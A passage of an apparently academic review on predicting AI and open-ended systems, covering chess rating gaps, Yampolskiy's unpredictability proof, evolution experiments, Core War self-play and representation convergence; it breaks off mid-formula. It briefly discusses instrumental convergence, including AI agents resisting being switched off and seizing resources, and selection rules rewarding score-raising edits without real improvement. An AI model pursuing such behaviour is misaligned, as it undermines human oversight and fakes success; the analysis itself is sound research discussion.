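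A language model can produce far more texts than its training data contains. It writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then drawing one. These probabilities are normally all above zero, so unless the sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, the model could produce any text that fits within its length limit. But knowing this is as uninformative as having the list of 10¹⁴⁷⁷ texts. A 1,000-token text in which each token has a probability of one in a thousand has a total probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰, so nobody will ever see it. Training affects which texts a model is likely to produce, so the disagreement is about whether those texts can contain new ideas.

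Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* that AI remains bounded by its representational framework. Most of them work at the company GaiaLogic, and they propose a different design. In their view, any system that draws inferences can learn only what its existing distinctions allow it to express, so its performance at a fixed purpose eventually reaches a ceiling. They call a language model a "remarkably sophisticated mirror of human language" that cannot generate its own goals.

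The mathematical part of their case uses descriptive complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. They hold that a system with a fixed design and a fixed starting state can't generate a history that contains irreducible new information. For a deterministic system, this follows from the kind of reasoning that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues apply to adaptation. The rule, the starting state and the step number together determine the state at any step, so the shortest description of that state can be only slightly longer than a description of the rule and the starting state.

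This limit still allows a great deal of discovery. A fairly short program could go through all texts in order of length, check each one with Lean, and stop at the first valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof might be millions of lines long, yet its descriptive complexity would be low, because the program needs little more than the checker and the statement to be proved. The search would take impossibly long, but the limit doesn't depend on running time. It therefore doesn't prevent a fixed system from finding a proof of any provable statement.

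Language models in use are not closed systems, because they receive random numbers, questions from users and, often, material from the internet. Hegelich and colleagues regard physical systems in general as fixed in the relevant sense, and look to groups that share a lasting external memory as a possible way around the limit. If the limit also applies to individual people, it is not evidence that language models are more confined than people are.

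The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence. Claude's improved result about the zeta function was new, so it can't have been in the training data. The AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture relied on the recursive code that Moshkovitz found alien. Language models can therefore produce results that people have not already written down, and can apparently use unfamiliar methods too.

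Whether any of this was transformational depends on which rules define the space. If they are the rules of logic built into Lean, every proof that Lean accepts is exploratory, because those rules did not change. But if the rules are the methods that specialists normally use, the new code may have changed them. Kekulé's ring was important partly because chemists later explored the space it opened up, and it is too early to know whether mathematicians will do the same with the code.

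*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) sets a higher standard, based on living things. Under this standard, an open-ended system rebuilds its own space of possibilities, including the variables that matter to it, its ways of measuring and acting, and the norms by which it succeeds or fails. A language model with frozen weights doesn't do this by itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine does part of it, since its agents rewrite the tools they use to inspect and change files, but they can't alter the tests that determine their scores.

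*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) calls for algorithms that can change the rules by which their own rules change. The 2026 Hyperagents system is a step toward this, because its agents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Every program such a system writes is still a finite text in a known programming language, so its possible programs could in principle all be listed. But by Rice's theorem, no algorithm could reliably pick out the harmful ones.

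## The view that results can be predicted even when actions cannot

Rice's theorem rules out a general method for working out what programs will do, but people often predict an outcome without knowing the steps, as a chess beginner does when expecting to lose to a champion. If the same is true of capable AI systems, an observer might know what they will achieve without knowing how.

### Vinge's principle

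The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about something like the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an online reference article on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account and states the lesson as Vinge's principle, that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, because anyone who could would be that smart themselves. For example, anyone who could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move.

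In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, considered what remains predictable when someone's actions are not. He is too weak a chess player to tell Kasparov's moves from those of a lesser grandmaster, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better is therefore a prediction about the result, that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. When a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive, and he would expect the same if the friend lived in a different part of the city.

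The prediction works because the driver corrects for obstacles. If roadworks close one street, the driver takes another, so many different routes end at the same place. Arbital's term for this state of knowledge is Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer becomes less confident about a system's actions and more confident about their outcome.

### Predicting the winner and predicting the moves

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts a number on this confidence. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

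*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A gap of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, that could mean 98 wins and two draws.

The gap between the best chess program and the best human is about this size. Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), and Magnus Carlsen was rated 2839 in September 2025, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025). The comparison is rough, because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess model with an online rating of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against other programs, a difference of 596 points. If the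 gap between Stockfish and Carlsen were overstated by that much, the true gap would be 217 points instead of 813, and Stockfish's expected score would still be 0.78.

Stockfish's moves are harder to predict, but far from random. Mészáros and colleagues trained a neural network to predict Stockfish's move without searching ahead. A typical position has about 30 legal moves. In ordinary positions, the network predicted Stockfish's top move 56.3% of the time and one of its top three 79.5% of the time. In puzzles with only one good move, it predicted the top move 70.5% of the time. In bizarre positions with as many as 15 knights, it predicted the top move 2% of the time.

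The amount of training data also matters. A network in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) that learned from far fewer positions matched Stockfish's move only 30.3% of the time. Even with 56.3% accuracy per move, a forecaster whose guesses were independent would have about a one in ten billion chance (0.563⁴⁰) of naming 40 moves in a row.

Expert humans can do worse than the networks when the positions are hard enough. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) gave four grandmasters positions chosen because AlphaZero's ideas in them were complex and unfamiliar. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 0%, 25%, 33% and 38% of them. After studying its calculations, they found it in 42% to 58% of new positions. Each player saw at most 48 positions, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that study can make AlphaZero's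 moves somewhat more predictable.

### An opponent who plays at random

Uncertainty about moves has a different effect when the moves are random. Arbital describes a hypothetical player called RandomBlue, which draws each move from the probabilities that an observer would give to Deep Blue's move in the same position. The observer is therefore exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. If RandomBlue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the move is probably a blunder, but if Deep Blue makes the same move, it has probably found something the observer missed, and the observer should expect to lose sooner.

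RandomBlue can lose a winning position through one unlucky random move, and it does not tend to make up for the mistake later. In a game between two copies of RandomBlue, uncertainty about the moves would therefore prevent anyone from confidently predicting which copy would win.

The observer's probabilities for each move therefore leave out the observer's belief that whatever Deep Blue plays will probably be good. Arbital points out that this is possible only because the observer can't work out all the consequences of each move. In a very simple game, such as noughts and crosses, an adult already knows the best play, so no opponent could be superhuman.

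### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

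The proof assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could also have made it. But a poor chess player can predict a deterministic chess program's moves by running a second copy with the same settings. Yampolskiy could reply that the player and the copy together play as well as the original. They do, but he defines a superintelligence only as smarter than any person, which doesn't rule out a person with a computer being its equal. The method may help little in practice, however, because running a copy of a superintelligence could be as dangerous as running the original.

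Partial prediction doesn't require equal ability either. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks that predicted Stockfish's move in 57% to 63% of positions. A network of the same size, trained on more games, was 686 Elo points weaker than the version of Stockfish it had learned from, which gives it an expected score of about 0.02 per game against that version. Yampolskiy's assumption has some truth in it, because predictive accuracy and playing strength tend to rise together. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), two models that matched Stockfish's move about 22% of the time had ratings near 1050, and one that matched it 40% of the time had a rating of 1521.

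Even if the proof were sound, it would show only that every predictor is sometimes wrong, and such a predictor could still be right 99% of the time. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as the inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he grants that statistical predictions can still be better than chance. The proof also doesn't identify which decisions are hard to predict. Even a beginner can predict a chess program's move when only one move is legal.

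Yampolskiy nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will forever make 100% safe AI impossible. This conclusion also requires that some of the unpredicted actions could be harmful, which is plausible for an AI acting in the world but false for a program that can only move chess pieces. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between using "impossible" to refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms and using it to mean "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy aims for the first sense, but his proof of unpredictability shows at most that people without help cannot predict perfectly. It sets no limit on how accurate an imperfect prediction can be.

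### Bostrom and Nielsen on what stays predictable

Vinge himself drew a more sweeping conclusion in 1993, when he wrote that superhuman intelligence would put an "opaque wall across the future". Five years later the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to respond to Vinge's idea, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. The 13 who responded included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen.

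In his *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Bostrom objects that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that nobody could know about such a future, not just that nobody does now. If so, people would have no reason to try to make the change go well, since they couldn't anticipate the effects of anything they did. He thinks it is reasonable to predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that if several competed, economic theory would explain some of their behaviour. He also expects a superintelligence to reshape the world to suit its values, which would be those of its creators unless they made a serious mistake. A forecaster could therefore list the values its creators might plausibly hold, and expect the world to settle into the state that best satisfies one of them.

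Bostrom's last prediction depends on knowing the goal, as Yudkowsky's predictions do. It also assumes there is no serious mistake, although preventing such mistakes is a large part of AI safety research. Bostrom also admits that someone who knew the goal might be unable to work out what would best satisfy it. For example, it isn't obvious what a universe with as much pleasure as possible would look like.

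Nielsen's argument doesn't depend on a goal. He considers an event predictable to the extent that people have reason to give its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability. Forecasters can also exclude some outcomes entirely. In 1982, physicists proved from principles known since the 1920s that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and this limit also applies to a superintelligence's devices. Nielsen is much less sure that anyone can forecast political and economic institutions.

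Vinge's reply was milder than his original claim. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, quotes him as saying that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Vinge added that this left open what form the later world would take, and that he liked speculation about it.

### Open-ended systems without a known goal

Yudkowsky's prediction that he will reach the airport depends on what he knows about the friend driving him. The friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city, and plans well enough to get him there. The friend must also keep the same goal until they arrive. Doubt about any of these conditions weakens the prediction. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure that a system could achieve a goal if it tried, but 60% sure that it has that goal and will keep it. The chance that it will pursue and achieve the goal is then only about 59%.

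Some open-ended systems meet these conditions. AlphaGo always aimed to win at Go, so an observer could expect it to beat an amateur without foreseeing any of its moves. But POET and novelty search have no such fixed goal. Someone who knows that a system is good at producing different behaviour can expect variety, but not any particular result.

In such cases, surprising actions may not be a sign of competence. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, discusses systems whose possible strategies people can't all hold in their minds. Usually this is because the system is smarter than they are, but he points out that a less capable system could also surprise people by searching where they have difficulty looking. The evolutionary algorithm that produced a radio receiver at the University of Sussex may be an example. Yampolskiy suggests estimating surprise as proportional to the difference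 in intelligence, but that rule would fail here. An observer can't predict what such a system will do, and can't predict that it will succeed on the grounds that it is more skilled.

### Substitutes for a goal

A system's rule for selecting artifacts is the closest substitute for a goal, and designers usually know the rule because they wrote it. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents that do well on coding tests, so a forecaster could expect its best score to rise without knowing which edits would raise it. However, the rule would also favour an edit that raised the score without making the agent better at coding.

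A selection rule also doesn't reliably reveal the goals of the agents it produces. Yudkowsky extends his reasoning to natural selection, where biologists can't predict the exact form of the next organism but can expect it to be reasonably good at surviving and reproducing in its surroundings. Yet natural selection also produced people who use birth control, even though it favors reproduction.

Shared instrumental aims might help predict results when an agent's final goal is unknown. Whatever an agent is trying to do, it will usually do better if it has more energy and computing power and nobody switches it off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. An engineer who found superconducting cables in it could still guess that they were there to carry electricity efficiently.

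If instrumental convergence holds, a forecaster could expect capable agents in an open-ended system to seek resources even if their final goals kept changing. Yampolskiy goes further, claiming that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals. This is too strong, since an agent whose only goal was to shut itself down would have no reason to stay switched on. Instrumental convergence also doesn't apply to artifacts without goals, such as proofs and molecules.

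Physical and mathematical limits apply to every artifact, whether or not it has a goal, and researchers are still finding new ones. For example, the proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November 2026 show that no system, however inventive, can compute the permanent with polynomially many additions and multiplications. Limits like these, including the physical law against copying an unknown quantum state, are the most secure of the substitutes, but they leave open most of what people worry about, such as a new pathogen.

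A forecaster can also try to infer a goal from past results. Arbital suggests that if a short description fits the consequences of an agent's earlier actions, those consequences may be its goal, and similar consequences are likely to follow. This could work well while a system keeps doing the same sort of thing, but an open-ended system may not do that for long.

### Success and side effects

A forecast of success covers only whether a system will reach its goal. Yudkowsky's friend, for example, could get him to the airport on time by driving through red lights. If an observer knows only that a system has a 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that it will succeed and also cause a particular harm could be anything from zero to 99%.

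Side effects are easy to overlook in chess because a game has hardly any. Yudkowsky notes that even a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might play knows that it won't upset the board. Outside such closed settings, Yampolskiy argues, infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and the great majority of them are unsafe. This doesn't show that harm is likely, since a capable agent doesn't choose its path at random, but the agent may choose a harmful path because it is efficient. In his later paper, Yampolskiy quotes a passage on how an AI could do many tasks better by taking control of resources that people would rather use for something else.

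Greater competence can therefore make success more predictable and side effects worse. Suppose an open-ended system designs drugs and selects molecules only for how well they bind to a target in the body. If the system is skilled, we have good reason to expect a molecule that binds well, but we can't infer from that skill that the molecule is safe to take.

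## Would a second run produce the same things? Evidence from evolution and machine learning

A forecaster who doesn't know a system's goal may still be able to learn from its earlier runs. If independent runs keep producing the same feature, the next run will probably produce it too, whether or not anyone understands why. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a test of this kind, comparing copies of an open-ended search. Biologists have been doing similar experiments for decades, prompted by an argument about whether evolution would repeat itself.

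### Replaying life's tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the distant past and letting it run again. He doubted that anything like humans would evolve even in a million replays. His reason was contingency, the dependence of an outcome on chance events and their order.

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould described two experiments. In one, the replay starts from identical conditions, so only later chance events can make a difference, while in the other a small detail differs at the start. Both matter to a forecaster, because a second run of a computer system might differ from the first only in its random numbers, or might also start from a slightly different program.

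In *Evolution*, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010) argues, contrary to Gould, that evolution is "remarkably predictable" because of convergence, the arrival at similar outcomes from different starting points. Madagascar and the American tropics have separate groups of strikingly similar poisonous frogs. The dinosaur group that includes birds evolved flight at least twice, and perhaps four times. Two very different kinds of single-celled organism, bacteria and archaea, each evolved a rotating motor that drives a tail. Conway Morris thinks life's problems have only a few good solutions, and that many different routes lead to them.

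Lists of repeated evolution are hard to turn into forecasts, because nobody knows how many lineages faced the same conditions and evolved differently. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but Blount, Lenski and Losos note that elephants, chameleons and the platypus each evolved only once. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats. Kiwis, moas and flightless parrots evolved there, but nothing much like the missing mammals did.

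It is also unclear how similar two outcomes must be to count as the same. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both pull grubs out of wood, but woodpeckers use a beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long finger. A forecast that an animal would evolve to extract grubs would have been right in both cases, but if it had also specified a beak, it would have been right only for woodpeckers.

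### Twelve populations of bacteria

Laboratory experiments solve the counting problem, because the researchers know how many populations they started. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Each day a researcher moves a hundredth of each culture into a flask of fresh medium, where the cells divide six or seven times before the small supply of glucose runs out. Lenski's laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. By 2018 the populations had passed 65,000 generations.

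The fitness of the twelve populations, measured by how well the bacteria compete with their ancestor, followed similar curves. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, reports that a typical population became about 70% fitter over 50,000 generations, while two populations typically differ by only a few percent. All twelve also evolved faster growth and larger cells. Many of the same genes mutated in several populations, but rarely at the same position in the DNA. Six populations evolved much higher mutation rates. Fitness varied considerably among the populations when researchers tested them on other nutrients.

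LTEE, the experiment's website, suggests that fitness is so repeatable because it combines the effects of all the underlying changes. As a simplified example, suppose there are 20 helpful mutations, each of which raises fitness by 5%, and every population acquires 11 of them at random. Each population's fitness then rises by the same 71%, since 1.05¹¹ is about 1.71. But there are 167,960 possible sets of 11 mutations, so two populations will almost never have the same set. An observer could therefore forecast fitness almost perfectly while having little chance of forecasting which mutations produced it. Similarly, coarse-graining a cellular automaton can give a regular description of a system whose details look random.

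Twelve runs also limit how confident a forecast can be. All twelve populations evolved larger cells, so a standard 95% confidence interval for the chance that a thirteenth would do so runs from 74% to 100%. In the one dramatic case where a trait evolved in only one population, the interval runs from 0.2% to 38%.

### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

The medium in Lenski's flasks contains plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved this ability, and its numbers then increased several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved it by 2018.

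The ability may have needed only one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any population at any time, or it may have depended on earlier mutations. Zachary Blount and his colleagues tested this by restarting the population from samples frozen at different points in its history. Later samples should be more likely than early ones to produce citrate users if the ability depended on earlier mutations, but equally likely if a single mutation was enough.

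*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that replays from 270 clones produced 17 new citrate-using mutants. These came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. The researchers also sequenced 29 clones and found the decisive mutation, a duplication that placed a copy of a citrate transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen. In the branch where the ability originally arose, 8 of 37 clones produced citrate users in the replays, compared with 4 of 152 in two other branches. At least two preparatory mutations therefore seem likely, one before the branches separated and one after.

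In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) investigated why citrate use took so long to evolve. Blount, Lenski and Losos describe the team's finding that using citrate would have been slightly beneficial to the ancestor, but that citrate-using mutants could not have competed with others that were rapidly getting better at using glucose. Those improvements then made citrate use harmful. By the time it was slightly beneficial again, competition had slowed enough for weak citrate users to survive and improve.

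The preparatory mutations have no known visible effect, which makes forecasting difficult. Someone watching the population at generation 25,000 would have seen nothing unusual. Replays could have revealed that its chances of evolving the ability had changed, but even then the ability was extremely rare, and the observer would have had to know to look for it.

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, challenged the idea that *E. coli* rarely evolves the ability to use citrate. They grew the bacteria in media where citrate was the only food, or where other food soon ran out, and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within as few as 12 to 100 generations. When they used Lenski's glucose and citrate levels but moved the bacteria to fresh medium weekly instead of daily, even his ancestral strain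 evolved the ability within 63 days. The four mutants they sequenced had the same class of mutations as Lenski's population. The researchers concluded that the rarity in Lenski's experiment was an artifact of its conditions.

This shows that citrate use evolves repeatably when bacteria spend days with little else to eat. The finding doesn't extend to Lenski's daily schedule, under which eleven of the twelve populations went tens of thousands of generations without evolving it. Each result is a good basis for forecasts only about its own conditions.

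Conway Morris accepts that the contingency in Lenski's experiment was real, but calls it "of only parochial relevance", since most other microorganisms can use citrate and some wild *E. coli* have gained the ability through DNA from other organisms. That is a fair reply if the question is whether some microbe will evolve to use citrate. But the contingency is important to someone who has to predict whether the bacteria in one particular flask will do so.

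### Separating adaptation, chance and history

In 1995 Michael Travisano and his colleagues used Lenski's populations to measure how much of an outcome is due to each of three causes. They took a clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, and founded three new populations from each clone. These 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. The analysis compares averages and spreads:

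- Adaptation is the change in the overall average from the clones to their descendants.
- Chance is the variation among populations that descend from the same clone.
- History is the variation between groups that descend from different clones.

Suppose two clones have trait values of 4 and 8. Three populations descended from the first clone end at 9, 10 and 11, and three descended from the second end at 11, 12 and 13. The overall average has risen from 6 to 11, so adaptation accounts for a gain of 5. The spread within each group, up to 1 on either side of its average, is the effect of chance. The two groups' averages differ by 2, which is the remaining effect of history, so evolution has erased half of the original difference of 4. A full analysis also allows for the small differences between group averages that chance alone would produce.

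In the real experiment, the clones differed greatly in their initial fitness on maltose, but their descendants soon became similarly fit. Researchers have since applied the same design to yeast, cyanobacteria and other organisms. *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (Bundy, Ofria and Lenski, 2021) summarises these experiments and reports that adaptation usually influences traits under strong selection, such as fitness, the most, while chance and history matter more for traits under weak selection. A forecaster may therefore not need to know much about a population's past to predict a strongly selected trait.

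Travisano and colleagues suspected that this would stop being true after a long enough history. Testing the idea on bacteria would take many years, but it is much quicker with digital organisms, self-copying programs like those in Tierra. Wagenaar and Adami (2004), in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, had already found that history mattered less, and adaptation more, when the new environment was unlike the old one. Adaptation was also slower when the two environments were similar.

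Bundy and colleagues also varied the length of the history. They used Avida, a digital world in which programs reproduce faster if they can perform certain logic functions. Ten populations evolved from one ancestor for an average of about 66,000 generations, in an environment that rewarded 38 functions. The researchers took the most common program from each population after 4%, 20% and 100% of that period. They used each of these 30 programs to found ten populations in each of two new environments, for a total of 600 populations. One environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

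When only the new functions were rewarded, adaptation affected final fitness far more than history did, even in the populations with the longest history. When the old functions were still rewarded too, history mattered as much as adaptation in those populations, probably because a population that had already evolved more of the old functions kept its lead. Knowing a system's past may therefore be most useful when its new task resembles the old one.

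### Performance, mechanism and detail

Blount, Lenski and Losos surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, including viruses, bacteria and multicellular organisms. They found that replicate populations often evolve in similar ways, but differ more in the traits behind fitness than in fitness itself, and still more in their genes. Closely related lineages also converge more often than distant ones. The experiments were too varied to combine in a formal meta-analysis, and the reviewers chose them to cover a range of designs.

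The trend fits Lenski's bacteria, whose populations evolved very similar fitness and had some mutated genes in common, but shared hardly any exact mutations. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports a similar contrast in viruses, whose history affected their genes but not their traits. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, adds that the same traits have often evolved in distantly related animals, plants and yeasts through independent mutations in the same genes. It can therefore be possible to predict the gene fairly well without being able to predict the exact mutation.

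There are several kinds of exceptions. In one surveyed study, five populations of algae evolved under raised carbon dioxide and responded in two very different ways. Some other studies found mutations in the same genes in populations whose traits varied. *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress* finds that both the traits and the genes that heat-stressed bacteria evolved depended on the genes they started with.

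Digital organisms provide two clearer exceptions. In the first phase of Bundy and colleagues' experiment, ten populations with the same ancestor and environment reached very different fitness levels, and the differences grew over time. Program length varied much less, so it was more repeatable than fitness.

*Robust monomer-distribution biosignatures in evolving digital biota* (2011) reports a low-level feature that did repeat: the mix of Avida's 28 instructions in evolved programs. The overall mix stayed largely the same even when the study changed how often mutation supplied particular instructions. Instructions needed for the rewarded computations remained common, while some that often killed a program remained rare.

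These exceptions suggest that the level of description is only a rough guide to what will repeat. A feature tends to repeat if selection pushes every run towards the same value, or if it averages over many small events. Both were true of fitness in Lenski's flasks, where the populations were mostly getting better at using the same sugar. In Avida, fitness depended more on which functions a population had discovered, so early discoveries could set populations apart. Open-ended systems may often resemble Avida, since they are supposed to keep making discoveries. If so, their performance is likely to repeat less closely than fitness did in Lenski's flasks.

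An outcome can depend on history and still be easy to predict. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports both extreme parallelism and frequent contingency in starved bacteria, by which it means that one mutation helps only after another has occurred. If the first mutation appeared in 95% of populations, and the second appeared in 90% of those but never without the first, about 86% of populations would have the second mutation even though it depends entirely on history.

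How far back the history goes may matter too. Smith, Smith and colleagues report in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* that both distant and recent history affected the fitness of bacteria, but only recent history did so predictably.

Replays can also show which of two competing lineages has better prospects. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage eventually beat a rival that had been fitter early on. When researchers restarted the contest from frozen samples, the same lineage tended to win again, because it was more likely to acquire large improvements later. The result was partly repeatable even though early fitness was misleading, as scores were for some ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

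### Programs that compete in Core War

Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine are too few to show much about what repeats. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) compares 96 runs of a simpler system. The system evolves programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash each other. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' code, or its own, so a small change in the code can reverse the result of a battle.

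Each run began with a different human-written warrior. In every round, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified programs to find one that did well against earlier champions, and the best became the new champion. This is a form of self-play, in which a system improves by competing with copies or earlier versions of itself. Kumar and colleagues then tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that the search had not used. They described a warrior's behaviour by its score against each of these opponents, and its code by a numerical summary from another AI model.

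Over the rounds, the champions beat or tied with more of the human-written warriors, and their behaviour became more similar across runs. But their code varied about as much between runs in late rounds as in early ones. Many of the biological experiments show the same contrast between performance and mechanism. The convergence in behaviour was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by pooling many runs. Some runs didn't show it. From the fitted curve, they estimate that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

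Part of the convergence may follow from the warriors getting better. Two warriors that each beat half of the opponents could beat entirely different halves, but two that each beat 85% must both beat at least 70% of them. All the runs also used the same language model, so they were not fully independent. This might have made the results more alike, although it evidently didn't make the code converge. Repeating the experiment with several models would help separate these explanations.

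Kumar and colleagues also tried to predict, from a program's code alone, how many human-written warriors it would beat or tie with. Measuring this directly takes 317 simulated battles of 80,000 steps each. A simple linear model using the numerical summaries of the code explained 46% of the variation in new cases, so its typical error was about 27% smaller than that from always guessing the average (1 − √0.54 ≈ 0.27). The improvement is modest, but the prediction required no battles, which shows that a rough forecast can take much less computation than a simulation. This is consistent with computational irreducibility, which concerns exact outcomes.

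### Whether trained networks converge

Engineers train many neural networks separately on similar data, which provides another kind of replay. Two networks will have different weights, the numbers set during training, so researchers usually compare their representations. A representation is the list of numbers a network produces from an input, such as a sentence or a photograph. If each network produces similar lists for "cat" and "kitten" but not for "cat" and "tractor", their representations agree in that respect.

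In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says the hypothesis covers models with different designs, training data and objectives, including models of different kinds of data, such as images and text. It adds that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are converging to. If the hypothesis is right, studying current models could reveal something about the representations of future ones.

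Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the evidence came from how researchers measure similarity. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is usually described as running from 0 for no similarity to 1 for a perfect match. But unrelated representations can score well above zero if they contain many numbers compared with the number of inputs tested. For two sets of independent random numbers, the simplest version of the score is roughly

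*d* / (*n* + *d*),

where *d* is the length of each list and *n* is the number of inputs. With lists of 100 numbers and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.09. With lists of 1,000 numbers, it is about 0.5, even though nothing connects the two sets. Larger models generally have longer lists, so they can seem to converge when they don't.

Deeper models also have more chances of getting a high score by luck, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs, while two with 48 layers each offer 2,304.

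Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling. They repeatedly matched each input's representation in one model with that of a random input in the other, recalculated the score each time, and counted only similarity above what shuffling normally produced. If the original score was the best match among many layers, they calculated the best match in the shuffled data too.

After this correction, the trend towards convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Models still agreed about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, even when image models were compared with text models, but not about the distances between them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that, in an idealised case with enough data, two learners with different training objectives agree on the order of distances between inputs but not on the distances themselves. An observer might therefore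 be able to forecast that a new model will place "kitten" closer to "cat" than to "tractor", but not how much closer.

Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Untrained models, whose parameters were still random, had a CKA similarity score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Training made the models less alike by this measure, so much of the similarity probably came from their shared design. Model size can inflate CKA scores, so the exact figures warrant caution.

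*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that design matters. Three models with one type of design were more similar to each other by CKA than to a fourth with a different design, although a nearest-neighbour measure did not separate them. Three of the four models grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. This suggests that the models had mostly learned which words occur together in text and had not converged on a deeper account of meaning, but four models are too few to settle the question.

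The language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* also depart from the usual pattern in biology, because their representations agreed more than their reasoning did. The study compares them to mammals, whose brains process the first stages of vision similarly but differ greatly in how they plan and act on what they see. Similar representations of a problem are therefore weak evidence that two models will solve it in the same way.

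## Do smooth average scores hide sudden changes in behaviour?

Averages over many small events tend to be similar from run to run. In language models they also change smoothly as the models grow, so engineers can predict a larger model's averages by extrapolation before paying to train it. Such a prediction can be accurate even if the individual behaviours that contribute to the average appear abruptly.

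### Scaling laws

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it does on average. A scaling law is a formula for how this loss falls as the model, its training data and the computing power increase. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe the relationship as a power law, which for computing power has the form

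*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*),

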